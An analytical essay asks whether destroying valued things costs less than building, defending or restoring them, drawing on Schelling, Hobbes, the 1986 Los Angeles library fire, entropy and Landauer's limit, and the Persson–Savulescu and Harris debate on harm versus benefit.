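# Is Destroying Valued Things Cheaper Than Building or Defending Them?

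## Three different claims: cheaper than building, than defending, than restoring

Many people believe that destroying something valuable takes fewer resources than making or protecting it. The belief appears in military strategy, political philosophy and recent writing about the long-term future, often as a passing remark with an example or two. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote that it is "easier to destroy than to create" in the 1966 preface to *Arms and Influence*, a book about military threats. Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026) reprints the preface. Schelling observed that a house that took several years of labor can be burned down in an hour for the price of a box of matches, and that twenty billion dollars of nuclear weapons can destroy more than twenty billion dollars of foreign investment can create.

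If the belief is true, nobody is very safe. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by secret plotting or by joining with others who face the same danger. He concluded that without a government to hold everyone in check, even the strong cannot rely on their strength, and the most reasonable protection is to strike first. People also farm, build and sail little, because someone will probably take what they produce, so the harm done by easy killing includes what people never make.

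Cheap destruction also gives a threatener leverage, which here means whatever they can extract from a victim by threatening to destroy something the victim values. Schelling's examples range from kidnapping to nuclear blackmail. *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, raises the concern that threats could cancel the gains from trade between groups with different values.

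But Schelling's house and Hobbes's murdered strongman illustrate different claims. Schelling compares burning a house with building one, while Hobbes compares how easily a man can be killed with how well he can protect himself. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. Neither example compares destroying something with restoring it.

### Four costs

A valued structure here means anything whose value depends on how its parts are arranged, such as a living body, a city, an archive or a civilization. A book is one too, since shredding it destroys the book even though all the paper remains. A gold bar mostly isn't, because it keeps nearly all of its price when melted.

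Four costs attach to a valued structure:

- Build cost is the resources (energy, matter, labor, time, knowledge) needed to make it the first time.
- Destruction cost is the resources needed to remove most of its value, given the defenses it has.
- Defense cost is the resources needed to keep expected losses from attack below a stated level.
- Restoration cost is the resources needed to bring it back after destruction, given whatever copies and plans survive.

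"Destruction is cheap" can therefore mean that destroying costs less than building, less than defending, or less than restoring. These costs depend heavily on the conditions in their definitions. The cost of destroying a library changes when a guard comes on duty, and the cost of restoring it changes when somebody copies the catalogue.

### A library and a match

Los Angeles built its Central Library between 1922 and 1926. On April 29, 1986, according to Calisphere, a University of California gateway to digitized archives, someone set fire to the fifth tier of the northeast book stack. Investigators concluded that the fire was deliberate, but nobody ever caught the arsonist. The arsonist needed a way in and something to light, while the library had taken about four years to build and another sixty years of collecting books. Starting the fire took so much less than building the library that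 no change in the accounting would close the gap.

But the fire did not destroy the library. The Los Angeles Public Library's *April 29 Marks 30th Anniversary of 1986 Fire* gives the loss as $2 million in damage to the building and $20 million to the contents, where planners had prepared for a possible loss of $160 million. About 85 percent of the total value survived. The book counts are less reliable, because the same account reports 400,000 volumes destroyed, a fifth of the holdings, but only 350,000 with any fire or water damage. Destruction cost, as defined above, is the cost of removing *most* of the value, and a match was not enough to do that in this case.

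The difference came from the defense. A smoke detector raised the alarm shortly before eleven in the morning. Conservation OnLine (1986) reports that 300 firefighters with 60 pieces of equipment fought the fire for more than seven hours, and 46 of them were injured. The library might easily have been lost anyway, since experts on library fires had predicted that a fire of this type would mean a complete loss. The price of a match therefore covered only an attempt to destroy the library, at odds nobody can now work out, and a reliable method would have cost more.

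Destruction and defense are hard to compare because the cost of destroying something depends on how it is defended. A match costs a few cents and a fire department costs millions of dollars a year, but those figures don't show that destruction is far cheaper than defense. A few cents is the cost of destroying a library with no defenses, and that price no longer applies once the owner has paid for them. The fire department also protects every other building in the city.

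Suppose a library is worth $160 million, and each year there is a one in a hundred chance that somebody tries to burn it down. Without defenses, every attempt succeeds, so the expected loss is $1.6 million a year. The owner wants to hold that below $100,000. Sprinklers and a night guard cost $400,000 a year and stop nineteen attempts out of twenty, which cuts the expected loss to $80,000, so the owner should clearly pay for them. An arsonist who wants an even chance of success must then make about fourteen attempts, risking arrest each time, or find a much more effective method.

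In this example, the owner spends more than the arsonist in most years, because the guard draws a salary whether or not anybody comes. That could change with a determined attacker. Who spends more depends on how many people want to burn the library, how badly they want to, and how much loss the owner will accept. It also depends on whether they care which library they burn, because an arsonist with no particular target can look for the worst-guarded one.

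Hobbes's remark belongs to this comparison, but it is weaker than it first sounds. The weak man in *Leviathan* needs either secrecy or accomplices, and accomplices add to what an attack requires. The strong man has no allies or police to protect him. Hobbes's evidence from ordinary life supports a milder claim. People lock their doors at night, and their chests even inside the house, although they know that laws and armed officers exist to punish thieves. These precautions are a real daily burden, but a lock costs little compared with what it protects.

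The third claim compares destruction with restoration. After the Los Angeles library fire, some 1,400 volunteers spent about eighty hours packing a million salvageable volumes into 100,000 cardboard boxes and moving them out. Conservation OnLine reported that drying and cleaning alone would cost at least $2 million. Salvaging the books still took little work compared with writing, printing and collecting them again. Other items were beyond repair. The Los Angeles Times' *Blaze Severely Damaged Several Book Collections* listed among the worst-hit parts of the library its microfilm of patents and a collection of business periodicals that included rare, irreplaceable trade journals. Patent offices keep their own records, so somebody could in principle film the patents again. But if no other library held a given journal, no amount of money could restore it.

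A 2025 fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, shows this more clearly, because so much else was equal. TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports that the fire burned 384 battery packs and took down 96 government systems, all but one of which had backups. The exception was G-Drive, the cloud storage where officials kept their work, which lost 858 terabytes. The government judged the drive hard to recover because it had no backup, according to Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery*. The cost of restoring data after the fire therefore ranged from manageable to prohibitive, depending on whether someone had arranged a backup long before. Even with backups for the other systems, government services stopped, and officials had to find extra money and staff to bring them back.

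Suppose that every book in the Los Angeles library had a scan in another city. An arsonist could still ruin a great deal of paper and close the building, but the texts would survive in the scans. To destroy the texts, the arsonist would have to reach the other city too, so the copies make the texts harder to destroy as well as easier to restore. How much this helps depends on what people valued. A scan preserves the words of a rare cookery book but doesn't help a collector who wanted that particular copy.

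### What destroying is not

Destroying a thing is different from conquering it, and can be far easier. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling pointed out that nobody believed the Russians could take New York or Chicago, though they could clearly destroy people and buildings there. Likewise, everyone took for granted that the United States could wreck a large part of Russia, but conquering the country and running its economy was virtually out of the question, except by threatening disaster until the Russians complied.

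A conqueror wants structures in working order, and most structures worth having need people to cooperate. Schelling argued that force alone can only achieve what requires no collaboration. Two armies can also block each other, but when two countries can hurt each other, one side's suffering does little or nothing to reduce the other's. So a country can be nearly impossible to invade and still very easy to ruin. Hobbes grouped destroying with subduing when he wrote that enemies try to "destroy or subdue one another". Much of the evidence on whether attackers or defenders win wars is about subduing.

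Nearly everything valuable falls apart if people stop looking after it. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, note that a good life takes a constant supply of food, shelter and medicine, while a bad one takes no effort. If neglect counted as destruction, then destruction would be free or even save money, as when a city stops repairing its library roof. But only the people in charge of the upkeep can destroy something this way, and it tends to be slow, whereas a stranger could burn the library down without anyone's permission. Upkeep also isn't spending on defense, because the roof would need repairs even if there were no arsonists.

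Finally, removing something good is different from creating something bad, a distinction Persson and Savulescu draw. A painless death removes whatever good the rest of a life would have held, while torture produces something bad in itself. The distinction matters for costs because a lasting bad has to be built and maintained. Prolonged torture requires someone to keep the victim alive and the prison running, which takes food, guards and repairs. Similarly, filling a library with convincing forgeries takes years of work, while burning it does not. So even if removing good things is cheap, it doesn't follow that creating bad things is cheap. Showing that would require a separate argument comparing the cost of building bad things with the cost of building good ones.

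### Which resources count

So far "cheap" has mostly meant cheap in money, but comparing other resources can give a different ranking. The damage to the Los Angeles library came to about a seventh of the feared total loss in money, so restoring the place looks much cheaper than building it. But restoring it took longer. Los Angeles Public Library's *The Central Library Fire 40 Years Later* dates the reopening to October 3, 1993, nearly seven and a half years after the fire, while the original construction took about four. Part of that delay had nothing to do with the arsonist, because the library had already hired architects to remodel and expand the building. Even so, restoring had a clear advantage over building only in money. A budget would also leave out the unpaid lifting done by those 1,400 volunteers.

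Destroying something can take less money than building it but more skill. Burning down a house takes less of both than building one, since any delinquent can burn Schelling's house but only a competent builder can put one up. With nuclear weapons, Schelling's twenty billion dollars buys more destruction than construction, but only for a country that knows how to make them, and few do. Many countries that can't build a bomb know how to build roads and power stations.

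An energy comparison depends on whose energy we count. A match releases roughly a thousand joules, while a kilogram of burning paper releases about fifteen million, so almost all of the energy that destroys a library comes from the library itself. A stone pyramid contains no such fuel, so anyone who wants to destroy it has to supply the energy. Both are valued structures that took years of human labor to build, but the energy an attacker must supply to destroy them differs greatly.

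Some of these costs exist only because of what people have not yet learned to do. Philosophers who write about the far future therefore often consider technological maturity, the state in which a civilization has nearly every capability that physics allows. Neither attackers nor defenders would then lack knowledge, so today's prices for weapons, locks and fire engines are a poor guide. Energy, matter and time would still be limited, and how much of them it takes to make something, compared with destroying it, would depend much more on physics than on who has the know-how.

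## The argument from entropy

The best-known physical reason for expecting destruction to be cheap is entropy, which measures how many arrangements the parts of a thing could have. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2016), gives most of the argument in one paragraph. Of all the states a system could be in, the useful ones are a tiny sliver, so almost any disturbance pushes it toward uselessness, whether that is a random jiggling or a whack from outside. A sand castle is gone the next day because wind, waves, seagulls and children are far more likely to push the grains into a shape that isn't a castle. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

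1. Far more arrangements of a thing's parts are worthless than valuable.
2. So an undirected disturbance almost always makes a valuable thing worse.
3. So destroying takes fewer resources than creating.

Pinker doesn't estimate any costs, though he repeats the Texas politician Sam Rayburn's remark that any jackass can kick down a barn, but building one takes a carpenter. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2013) does discuss costs in *Our Security Models Will Never Work*. He writes that "entropy is on their side" when describing attackers, because destroying something is easier than preventing the destruction, defending against it or recovering from it. He groups defense with recovery, although their costs can be very different. Schneier thinks society mostly wins anyway, because attackers can't do enough damage to bring it down, but he doubts this will last as weapons improve.

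The claims about arrangements and accidents are mostly right. The trouble comes in the move from accidents to costs.

### Counting arrangements

If you roll two dice, six combinations add up to seven and only one adds up to two, so sevens come up six times as often. HyperPhysics' *Entropy as Time's Arrow*, a teaching page, uses dice to introduce multiplicity, the number of detailed arrangements that fit one overall description. Entropy is the logarithm of that number times a constant:

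S = k ln W

Here W is the multiplicity, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per degree. Because of the logarithm, entropies add when multiplicities multiply. Two pairs of dice can each total seven in 6 × 6 = 36 ways, and ln 36 is twice ln 6.

The molecules of a gas never stop moving, so their arrangement keeps changing, and the gas ends up fitting whichever description covers the most arrangements. This outcome is so likely for anything with that many molecules that physicists treat it as a law. The second law of thermodynamics states that the entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges nothing with its surroundings, never decreases.

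A building site is not an isolated system, so bricks can become a house as long as entropy rises at least as much somewhere else, which it does in the diesel engines and in the bricklayers' muscles. Nothing in the second law of thermodynamics concerns how fast entropy rises or what is valuable. In *Entropy as Disorder*, the physicist Dan Styer (2019) gives the example of a bottle of Italian dressing that has stood still for a while. The bottle is at its maximum entropy even though the oil lies neatly on top of the vinegar. A bowl of smashed ice looks messier than a bowl of water, but the water has the higher entropy.

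Styer also points out that entropy belongs to a pool of possible arrangements, so a single arrangement has no interesting entropy of its own. He scattered 169 squares at random over 1,225 sites, then did it again with a rule that no two squares could touch, and asked hundreds of people which picture came from the larger pool. Most, including physics researchers, chose the smooth and even picture, which was made under the extra rule and so came from the smaller pool. People are poor judges of entropy by eye, so the look of a heap of rubble is weak evidence about its entropy.

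This means that the claim about worthless arrangements is about what people value, so physics can't settle it. It still seems true of most things. Shuffling the letters on a page, for example, almost never produces another page worth reading. But swapping two identical bricks doesn't change a house, and one misprint doesn't ruin a book. A disturbance also has to be large enough to change anything, and leaning on a brick wall rarely damages it. Finally, some destruction is directed. An arsonist who chooses where to start a fire can do far more damage than a random spark, and we can't work out how much more by counting arrangements.

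### A hundred thousand bricks

Suppose a building consists of 100,000 bricks that weigh 250 tonnes together and stand three meters above the ground on average. To be generous to the argument, suppose also that every brick has its own proper place, so that only one ordering is right out of 100,000! (that is, 100,000 × 99,999 × 99,998 and so on down to 1, a number with more than 450,000 digits). Shuffling the bricks then raises the entropy by k ln(100,000!), and the logarithm comes to about 1.05 million. Multiplying by the temperature gives the least work that could undo the shuffle:

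k T ln(100,000!) ≈ (1.38 × 10^-23) × 293 × (1.05 × 10^6) ≈ 4 × 10^-15 joules

A single medical X-ray photon carries about that much energy. When the same bricks fall to the ground, they release their weight times their height:

250,000 kg × 9.8 × 3 m ≈ 7 million joules

The fall involves more than a billion trillion times as much energy as the shuffle. Specifying every brick's position and tilt to within the width of an atom would raise the shuffle's figure only ten or twenty times, so the gap would still be enormous.

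Some scientists would not count the shuffle at all. The chemist Frank Lambert argues in *Shuffled Cards, Messy Desks, and Disorderly Dorm Rooms* that moving large objects around does not change their thermodynamic entropy at all, since the molecules in each brick or playing card stay the same wherever it lies. He argues that the entropy increases in whatever moves the objects, such as the card dealer's muscles or the wind. According to HyperPhysics, a stacked and a jumbled pile of bricks at the same temperature have almost identical entropies. The disagreement hardly matters here, because warming just one of the bricks by a millionth of a degree adds about 500 billion times as much entropy as shuffling all of them.

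The second law does favor the fall, because those 7 million joules end up as heat in the rubble, the ground and the air, which raises entropy a great deal. The untidiness of the pile, which the counting argument is about, contributes almost nothing. So entropy explains why earthquakes knock houses down and never put them up, but it explains very little about what building or demolishing a house costs.

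### Where the price comes from

The price of destruction depends partly on stored energy. Lifting the bricks took energy, and whoever knocks the building down gets to use it for free, just as the arsonist in Los Angeles used the energy in the paper. That energy was a small part of the building's cost, since seven million joules is about two kilowatt-hours, or well under a dollar's worth of electricity. Firing the bricks takes very roughly 2 million joules per kilogram, tens of thousands of times more than lifting them. Toppling the walls doesn't undo the firing, and a salvage crew could sell many of the bricks.

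Attackers also have to overcome whatever holds the thing together. If the bricks form free-standing walls six meters high and thirty centimeters thick, tipping one over means rotating it until its center of gravity is above its bottom edge, which raises the center by a little under four millimeters. Doing this to all 250 tonnes takes about 9,000 joules, roughly the work a person does climbing four flights of stairs. The walls then fall on their own, releasing 800 times as much energy.

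The attacker's large advantage comes from the shape of the walls. The height of the hump is roughly the wall's thickness squared divided by four times the wall's height. Doubling the thickness therefore makes the hump four times as high and the wall twice as heavy, so toppling it takes about eight times as much energy. Corners, floors and steel ties raise the barrier further. A similar energy barrier lets diamonds last for billions of years. Graphite is the more stable form of carbon at ordinary temperatures and pressures, but a diamond's atoms would have to break strong bonds before they could rearrange into graphite.

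Building also takes knowledge and precision that wrecking doesn't. A bricklayer has to start from the foundations and set each brick within a few millimeters of its place, while someone with a bulldozer can knock the walls down in almost any order and let the bricks land anywhere. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould builds his case in *The Great Asymmetry* (1998) on this difference, arguing that complex systems can only come about step by step but can be destroyed in a minute fraction of the time. He took the idea from the mathematician Lagrange, who said after the chemist Lavoisier was guillotined that it took only an instant to cut off his head, and that France might not produce another like it in a century.

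Gould's argument is about time and sequence. It doesn't depend on thermodynamics, and I think that makes it the better argument. Some of his examples exaggerate the gap between creating and destroying, though. He compares the single blow that killed the last moa, a giant flightless bird of New Zealand, with the millions of years that moas took to evolve. That blow was enough only because earlier hunters had killed all the others, so the effort of wiping out the species includes their work too.

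Counting arrangements does matter for knowledge, for reasons unrelated to heat. A list of where each of the 100,000 bricks belongs takes up about 190 kilobytes, less than most photographs on a phone, but discovering it may have taken a great deal of effort. Similarly, someone who knows the combination to a lock with a million possibilities can write it on a slip of paper, while a stranger who tries them one by one will need about half a million attempts on average. The effort of writing down the answer is proportional to ln W, while the effort of searching blindly for it is proportional to W.

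The counting argument does support one comparison. Making something for the first time, when nobody knows which arrangements work, can take vastly more effort than breaking it. Much of that gap closes once somebody has the plans. The number of possible arrangements can also help the defender, because a burglar has to search for the combination that the lock's owner simply picked.

### The price of a bit

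Information consists entirely of arrangement, so it ought to be the entropy argument's best case, and physics does set a minimum energy for erasing it. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit, meaning resetting a memory cell to a standard state whatever it held before, must release at least k T ln 2 of heat. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, put this at about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature, and add that modern computers use about a billion times more. Reaching the limit exactly would require an infinitely slow process, so nobody can do it, but *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) reports that experiments have come remarkably close.

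Landauer's limit for erasing the 858 terabytes that the South Korean government lost in the Daejeon fire is about 20 millionths of a joule. Even at a billion times that limit, erasing the data would take only 20,000 joules, enough to warm a mug of water by about twenty degrees.

The limit applies to resetting, or tidying. Turning N random cells into N zeros takes at least N k T ln 2 of work. According to *An All-Or-Nothing Flavor to the Church-Turing Hypothesis* (2017), someone who lets N zeros become random can in principle extract the same amount of work from the surrounding heat. Scrambling can therefore yield work, while tidying requires it. This is an exact form of the asymmetry the entropy argument needs. For the whole Daejeon drive, the amount is 20 millionths of a joule in each direction.

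Writing need not take even that much energy. Charles Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, argues that a machine can in principle copy data onto blank storage without using energy, because it could run the same step backward. The reverse operation, clearing one of two copies known to be identical, can also take no energy. Physics therefore requires almost no minimum energy to write or erase a text. How hard either is in practice depends on the machinery, on access to the storage, and on whether anybody has another copy.

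### Hard to break, easy to make

Destroying something sometimes takes more work than making it. A mill needs about 15 kilowatt-hours to grind a tonne of granite into fine sand, nearly two thousand times what the falling bricks release per tonne, and all of that energy has to come from outside the rock. Removing an inscription from a granite face without a trace means grinding the whole surface down to the depth of the letters, while the mason only had to cut the letters. Making the words unreadable takes less work.

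Any one copy of Euclid's *Elements* burns as easily as another book, but destroying the work would mean finding every copy in the world. Gardeners have a similar problem with bindweed, which nobody had to plant. Pulling up one plant is easy, but getting rid of bindweed can take years because it grows back from a scrap of root and the gardener has to remove it again each time.

Order can also form without anyone's effort. Salt water left in the sun forms cubic crystals as it evaporates, and if the crystals are crushed and dissolved in water, they will grow again the same way. Salad dressing separates back into layers after it is shaken. Neither process violates the second law, since the evaporating water carries entropy away from the salt, and the separated dressing has more entropy than the shaken one. In these cases, disturbance doesn't cause lasting loss, because the ordered state returns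 by itself.

### Growing and decaying

Living things are the most important kind of order that makes itself. The physicist Jeremy England published an inequality in 2013 that seemed to tie the thermodynamic cost of their growth to how fast they fall apart:

Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

The argument concerns replicators, things that copy themselves, such as bacteria. Δs is the entropy produced in making one copy, in units of k. Each replicator makes copies at rate g and decays at rate δ. The argument starts from a general result: the more likely a process is to run forward than backward, the more entropy it must produce. If a bacterium is much more likely to divide than its offspring is to turn back into food, then dividing must produce a lot of entropy. As a universal law, this would mean that making anything able to multiply fast and last long must produce a lot of entropy.

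Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, proved that no such law exists. He first extended the inequality from a single replicator to a population of n, under standard assumptions about well-mixed chemicals, where it becomes

σ ≥ ln(g/δ) + ln n

with σ standing for the entropy that it takes to make one replicator, apart from the effect of crowding. The right-hand side grows without limit as the population grows, but σ is a fixed, finite number. So no replicator can multiply at a steady rate per individual and also turn back into its own ingredients at a steady rate per individual.

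Real replicators avoid this by decaying into something else. A dead bacterium breaks down into waste, not back into the sugar and oxygen it consumed. Growth and decay are then separate processes, and the entropy produced by one sets no general limit on the speed of the other. England had estimated that the gut bacterium *E. coli* produces about 3.3 × 10^11 units of entropy per division. About five cells in ten thousand die in each generation, and at that death rate the original inequality requires at least 7.6 units. The inequality holds, but Kolchinsky notes that its two sides differ by a factor of about 50 billion, so it constrains nothing in practice.

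His proof covers only replicators, but the reason behind it applies much more widely. Burning a library doesn't reverse the writing and printing that produced its books, so we can infer almost nothing about how hard it will be to burn from the work that went into it. Burning it usually takes far less work than creating it did, but thermodynamics doesn't guarantee this.

### Slow growth, rapid ruin

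People who think destruction is easy also often quote the Roman philosopher Seneca, who wrote that growth is slow and ruin is rapid. The chemist Ugo Bardi named this pattern the Seneca effect, and *Science and the Future* (2013) traces the line to the ninety-first of Seneca's *Letters to Lucilius*. Seneca was writing about a fire that had destroyed Lyon in a single night, but Bardi's models don't include fires or attackers.

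The simplest version of the model, in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (Bardi, Falsini and Perissi, 2018), has two stocks, natural resources and the economy. The economy draws on the resources at a rate that depends on the size of both, and also wears out. If the resources don't renew themselves, production rises and falls along a symmetrical bell curve, so the decline is no faster than the growth.

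The asymmetry appears when the model includes more stocks, such as pollution and "bureaucracy", a term that covers the army, the court, the nobility and the priests. Both grow by drawing on the economy, and they grow late, so they are large by the time resources run short. The economy then takes in less while losing as much to them as before, or more. The paper compares this to a "candle burning at both ends".

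A separate model in *Science and the Future* shows a similar sudden drop, caused by the cost of safety. Gross wealth grows by 3 percent a year, but people demand ever smaller risks, and meeting that demand takes a growing share of that wealth. Net wealth rises for about 115 years, then plunges in about 15. Limiting growth to 2 percent a year postpones the plunge by about 60 years. If a model like this resembles any real society, it illustrates the danger of overspending on protection, not the danger of cheap attacks.

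The steepness of the cliff depends on the modeler's assumptions. In *Revisiting the Human and Nature Dynamics model*, Grammaticos, Willox and Satsuma (2019) built a small model of a population, its renewable resources and its reserves. With different settings it produced slow collapses, fast collapses, endless cycles and stable societies. One set of numbers gave a nearly symmetrical rise and fall. They turned this into a Seneca cliff mainly by raising the parameter for how strongly a shortage of reserves cuts the population. With the higher setting, a population with no reserves shrinks at a rate of 4 in the model's units instead of 1, while the maximum growth rate stays the same. Grammaticos and colleagues warn against making realistic predictions from such models unless the parameters are known very precisely.

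Even a real and very sudden collapse can be expensive to cause. A demolition crew may spend weeks cutting columns and placing charges in a tower that then falls in ten seconds. Rust can take fifty years to ruin a bridge, but nobody has to spend money to cause it. Speed does matter to defenders, because it limits how much they can do once the damage has begun. The Los Angeles library burned slowly enough for firefighters to save most of it, but they could have done nothing about a building that fell in ten seconds.

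## Complex things that fail when any one part fails

Many valuable things work only while a long list of conditions holds, so removing one condition can stop the whole thing from working. A demolition crew, for example, can bring down a tower without breaking every beam. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) use this to argue that harming people is easier than benefiting them.

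They first made the claim in 2008 while arguing for moral enhancement, which means making people more altruistic and fair-minded, possibly with drugs or genetic changes. They feared that science was putting mass killing within reach of small groups and even individuals, so that a few wicked people could ruin everyone's future. Their first premise was that to cause great harm is "much easier than to benefit to the same extent". In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the bioethicist John Harris called that premise "totally implausible". Philosophers haven't settled the matter since. Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, describe the premise as relatively uncontroversial and then list Harris's counterexamples among the notable criticisms.

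### A driver and a house of cards

Anyone who drives through a busy town could kill a number of people by steering into a crowd, but almost nobody has a daily chance to save as many. To do that, a driver would have to come across many people in danger and be able to remove the danger. Persson and Savulescu point out that such situations are rare and beyond the driver's control.

Harming someone here means acting so that the person ends up worse off than they would have been without the action. Benefiting someone means making them better off by the same comparison, so leaving people alone doesn't count. If it did, drivers would benefit every pedestrian they didn't hit, and benefiting people would be easier than harming them.

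Persson and Savulescu also argue that a person needs countless conditions to stay alive, and that removing any one of them takes away all the good that the rest of the person's life would have held. A rescue supplies only one of those conditions, and the person will still need all the others tomorrow. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls when someone removes one card but stands only while "all or most" of the cards stay in place. They conclude that even if saving a life were as easy as taking one, it would do less good than killing does harm. This assumes that the life is worth living, because killing would be a benefit if the life were worse than death.

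"Easier" could mean that chances to harm come up more often, that each harmful act makes a bigger difference, or that harming takes fewer resources. The driver example is mostly about how often chances come up, and the point about sufficiency concerns the size of the difference. Only the house of cards example directly addresses the resources needed.

The claim about size conflicts with Persson and Savulescu's own definition of a benefit. Suppose a surgeon removes a burst appendix from a patient who would otherwise have died that night, and the patient lives another forty years. Compared with what would have happened without the operation, the benefit is forty years of life. A murderer who killed the same patient the next morning would take away the same forty years. The patient also needs thousands of meals to live that long, but the murder takes away forty years only if those meals would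 have been there too. If a bus would have killed the patient a week later, the benefit and the loss are both a week. Persson and Savulescu credit the rescuer with only a share of the patient's future but hold the killer responsible for the loss of all of it. Dividing credit makes sense when deciding whom to praise, but it doesn't change how much difference the operation made.

### Harris's objections

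Harris imagined a madman with a doomsday machine who can destroy the world in an instant. He argued that a good consequentialist, someone who judges actions by their results, could save the world just as quickly by killing the madman first. Persson and Savulescu replied that the rescuer would still do less good than the madman would do harm, because the destruction would be permanent, while the rescued world could be destroyed tomorrow by another madman or an asteroid. Harris himself had written that safety can never be ensured.

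Harris is right about the size of the effect. If, after the rescue, there is a 1 percent chance each year that something else ends the world, humanity would survive about a hundred more years on average. The madman would have taken away those same years, so the other dangers reduce the value of the rescue and the harm of the crime by the same amount.

But Harris's example leaves out most of the work of defense. His consequentialist already knows who has the machine and can reach him in time, but finding out who has it may take the most work. The rescuers also have to succeed every time. If fifty madmen try over the years and the rescuers have a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance that they stop all fifty is only about 60 percent.

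In 2008 Persson and Savulescu pointed to the gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in a couple of minutes, and said that it is almost never possible to save that many lives as quickly. Harris answered that someone who raises the alarm when a school catches fire may well do so. In December 2009 a passenger named Jasper Schuringa jumped on a man who was trying to set off a bomb on Flight 253 to Detroit, which had 290 people on board. Schuringa probably saved nine times as many lives as the gunman took, in about the same time.

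Persson and Savulescu reply that such situations are exceedingly rare. That is a good answer to how often people get the chance, but it doesn't show that rescue takes more resources than attack. Schuringa needed courage and a few seconds, while the bomber needed explosives and a way to get them past airport security. On that flight, stopping the attack took fewer resources than mounting it, though Schuringa was lucky that the device burned instead of exploding. How often people can save lives also depends on how much danger there is. In a town with a cholera epidemic, anyone with clean water, sugar and salt may be able to save lives all day.

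Harris's other example about speed is weaker. He says giving 32 children a polio vaccine on sugar lumps would take about as long as the shooting did. But polio paralyzes only about one in two hundred of the children it infects, and kills at most a tenth of those it paralyzes. Even if all 32 children would otherwise have caught polio, the doses would save roughly a hundredth of a life among them. Vaccination saves many lives because health workers give an enormous number of doses.

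### Cheap donations

Charitable donations are a more serious problem for the claim about opportunity, and Persson and Savulescu raise it themselves. They accept that most people in affluent countries could relatively easily save 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to the most cost-effective aid agencies. This opportunity doesn't depend on there being a bomber to stop.

The figure of 1,350 lives looks much too high. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for several thousand dollars, so saving that many would cost several million dollars. But if each life costs $5,000, somebody who gives $5,000 a year for forty years could save about forty people. Persson and Savulescu think a typical person could single-handedly kill a two-digit number of people, so the donor could save roughly as many people as the driver could kill.

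They answer that donors can do so much only because of special circumstances, namely huge global inequality and the work of people who built the aid agencies, so donors can't claim all the credit. But the driver also depends on other people, who made the car and built the road. Harris makes a similar point about guns and vaccines, which took a very long time to develop but now act quickly.

Their better answer is that institutions restrain killing. Pilots, doctors and chefs all have many lives in their hands, and laws and security measures discourage them from abusing that power. For a fair comparison, Persson and Savulescu say, we should imagine a world without those restraints, in which "harm agencies" offered killing as cheaply as aid agencies offer rescue. Killing might well be cheaper than saving in that world. But that would be the cost of attacking people without their present defenses,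 just as a match is all it would cost to burn down a library with no smoke detectors or fire department. In the actual world, the police would soon stop anyone who opened a harm agency.

The donations show that affluent people can save many lives without waiting for an emergency, but not that saving lives is as cheap as killing. The donor spends $200,000 over forty years, while the driver uses a car he already owns, though he will probably lose his freedom.

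### Smallpox

Persson and Savulescu put the number of people smallpox killed in the twentieth century at 300 million, and Harris quotes an estimate of 300 to 500 million. The World Health Organization began an intensified eradication program in 1967, and the last natural case occurred ten years later. Harris argues that a permanent measure like this saves at least as many people as the disease used to kill, because it prevents next year's deaths as well as this year's.

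Persson and Savulescu reply that the smallpox eradication program took ten years and had to reach every country, including the worst-run ones. Deliberately releasing the virus could start a global epidemic much faster, and they think it would kill at least as many people as the program saved. Releasing it would also take less medical knowledge, because protecting people required discovering a vaccine, whereas colonial settlers spread smallpox with infected blankets.

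They are probably right about speed and knowledge. But their "rough, generous estimate" of 300 million lives saved in ten years confuses how long the work took with how long the benefit has lasted. The work took ten years, but it has been saving lives ever since. Smallpox was killing around two million people a year when the program began, so at that rate eradication has prevented something like 100 million deaths by now. The usual estimate of the program's cost is about $300 million, or $3 a life, so this defense cost roughly a thousandth of what GiveWell's top charities need to save a life.

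Their estimate for an attack also leaves out the public health response. Governments hold stocks of smallpox vaccine, and health workers know how to trace contacts and isolate patients. But countries stopped routine vaccination after the disease disappeared, so most people alive today have no immunity. The benefit of eradication lasts only as long as nobody brings the virus back, which fits Persson and Savulescu's claim that good things need continuing support.

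Their last and strongest reply is that even if protecting people against smallpox were as easy as infecting them with it, an attacker could choose something else. They gave the example of Ebola, for which nobody had a vaccine practical for civilians in 2011. Regulators have since approved one, which narrows that gap, but defenders still have to close every such gap because an attacker needs only one.

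The program was difficult for the same reason. One surviving chain of infection would have been enough to bring the disease back, so the health workers had to find every case, even though they were the side trying to destroy something.

### A hundred parts

The burden of needing everything can be calculated. Suppose a machine has n parts, it works only if all of them work, and each part works with probability p regardless of the others. The chance that the whole machine works is then

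P = pⁿ

If a machine has 100 parts that each work 99 percent of the time, P is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. With 1,000 such parts, the machine works about once in 23,000 tries. For a machine with 100 parts to work 99 percent of the time, each part has to work about 99.99 percent of the time, because the permitted 1 percent of failures is split among all 100 parts.

The 37 percent figure assumes that the parts fail independently. If a single cause, such as a power cut, stopped them all together on one day in a hundred, the machine would work 99 percent of the time. If each part failed on a different day, so that one was always broken, the machine would never work.

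The same reasoning applies to costs. Suppose each of the 100 parts costs $1,000 to make and $1,000 to break. Building the machine costs $100,000, while stopping it costs $1,000. No part is cheaper to break than to make, so the whole gap exists because the builder needs all the parts to work and the attacker has to break only one. This is the best version of the house-of-cards argument, since it doesn't depend on how often people get the chance to do harm or on who deserves credit for a rescue.

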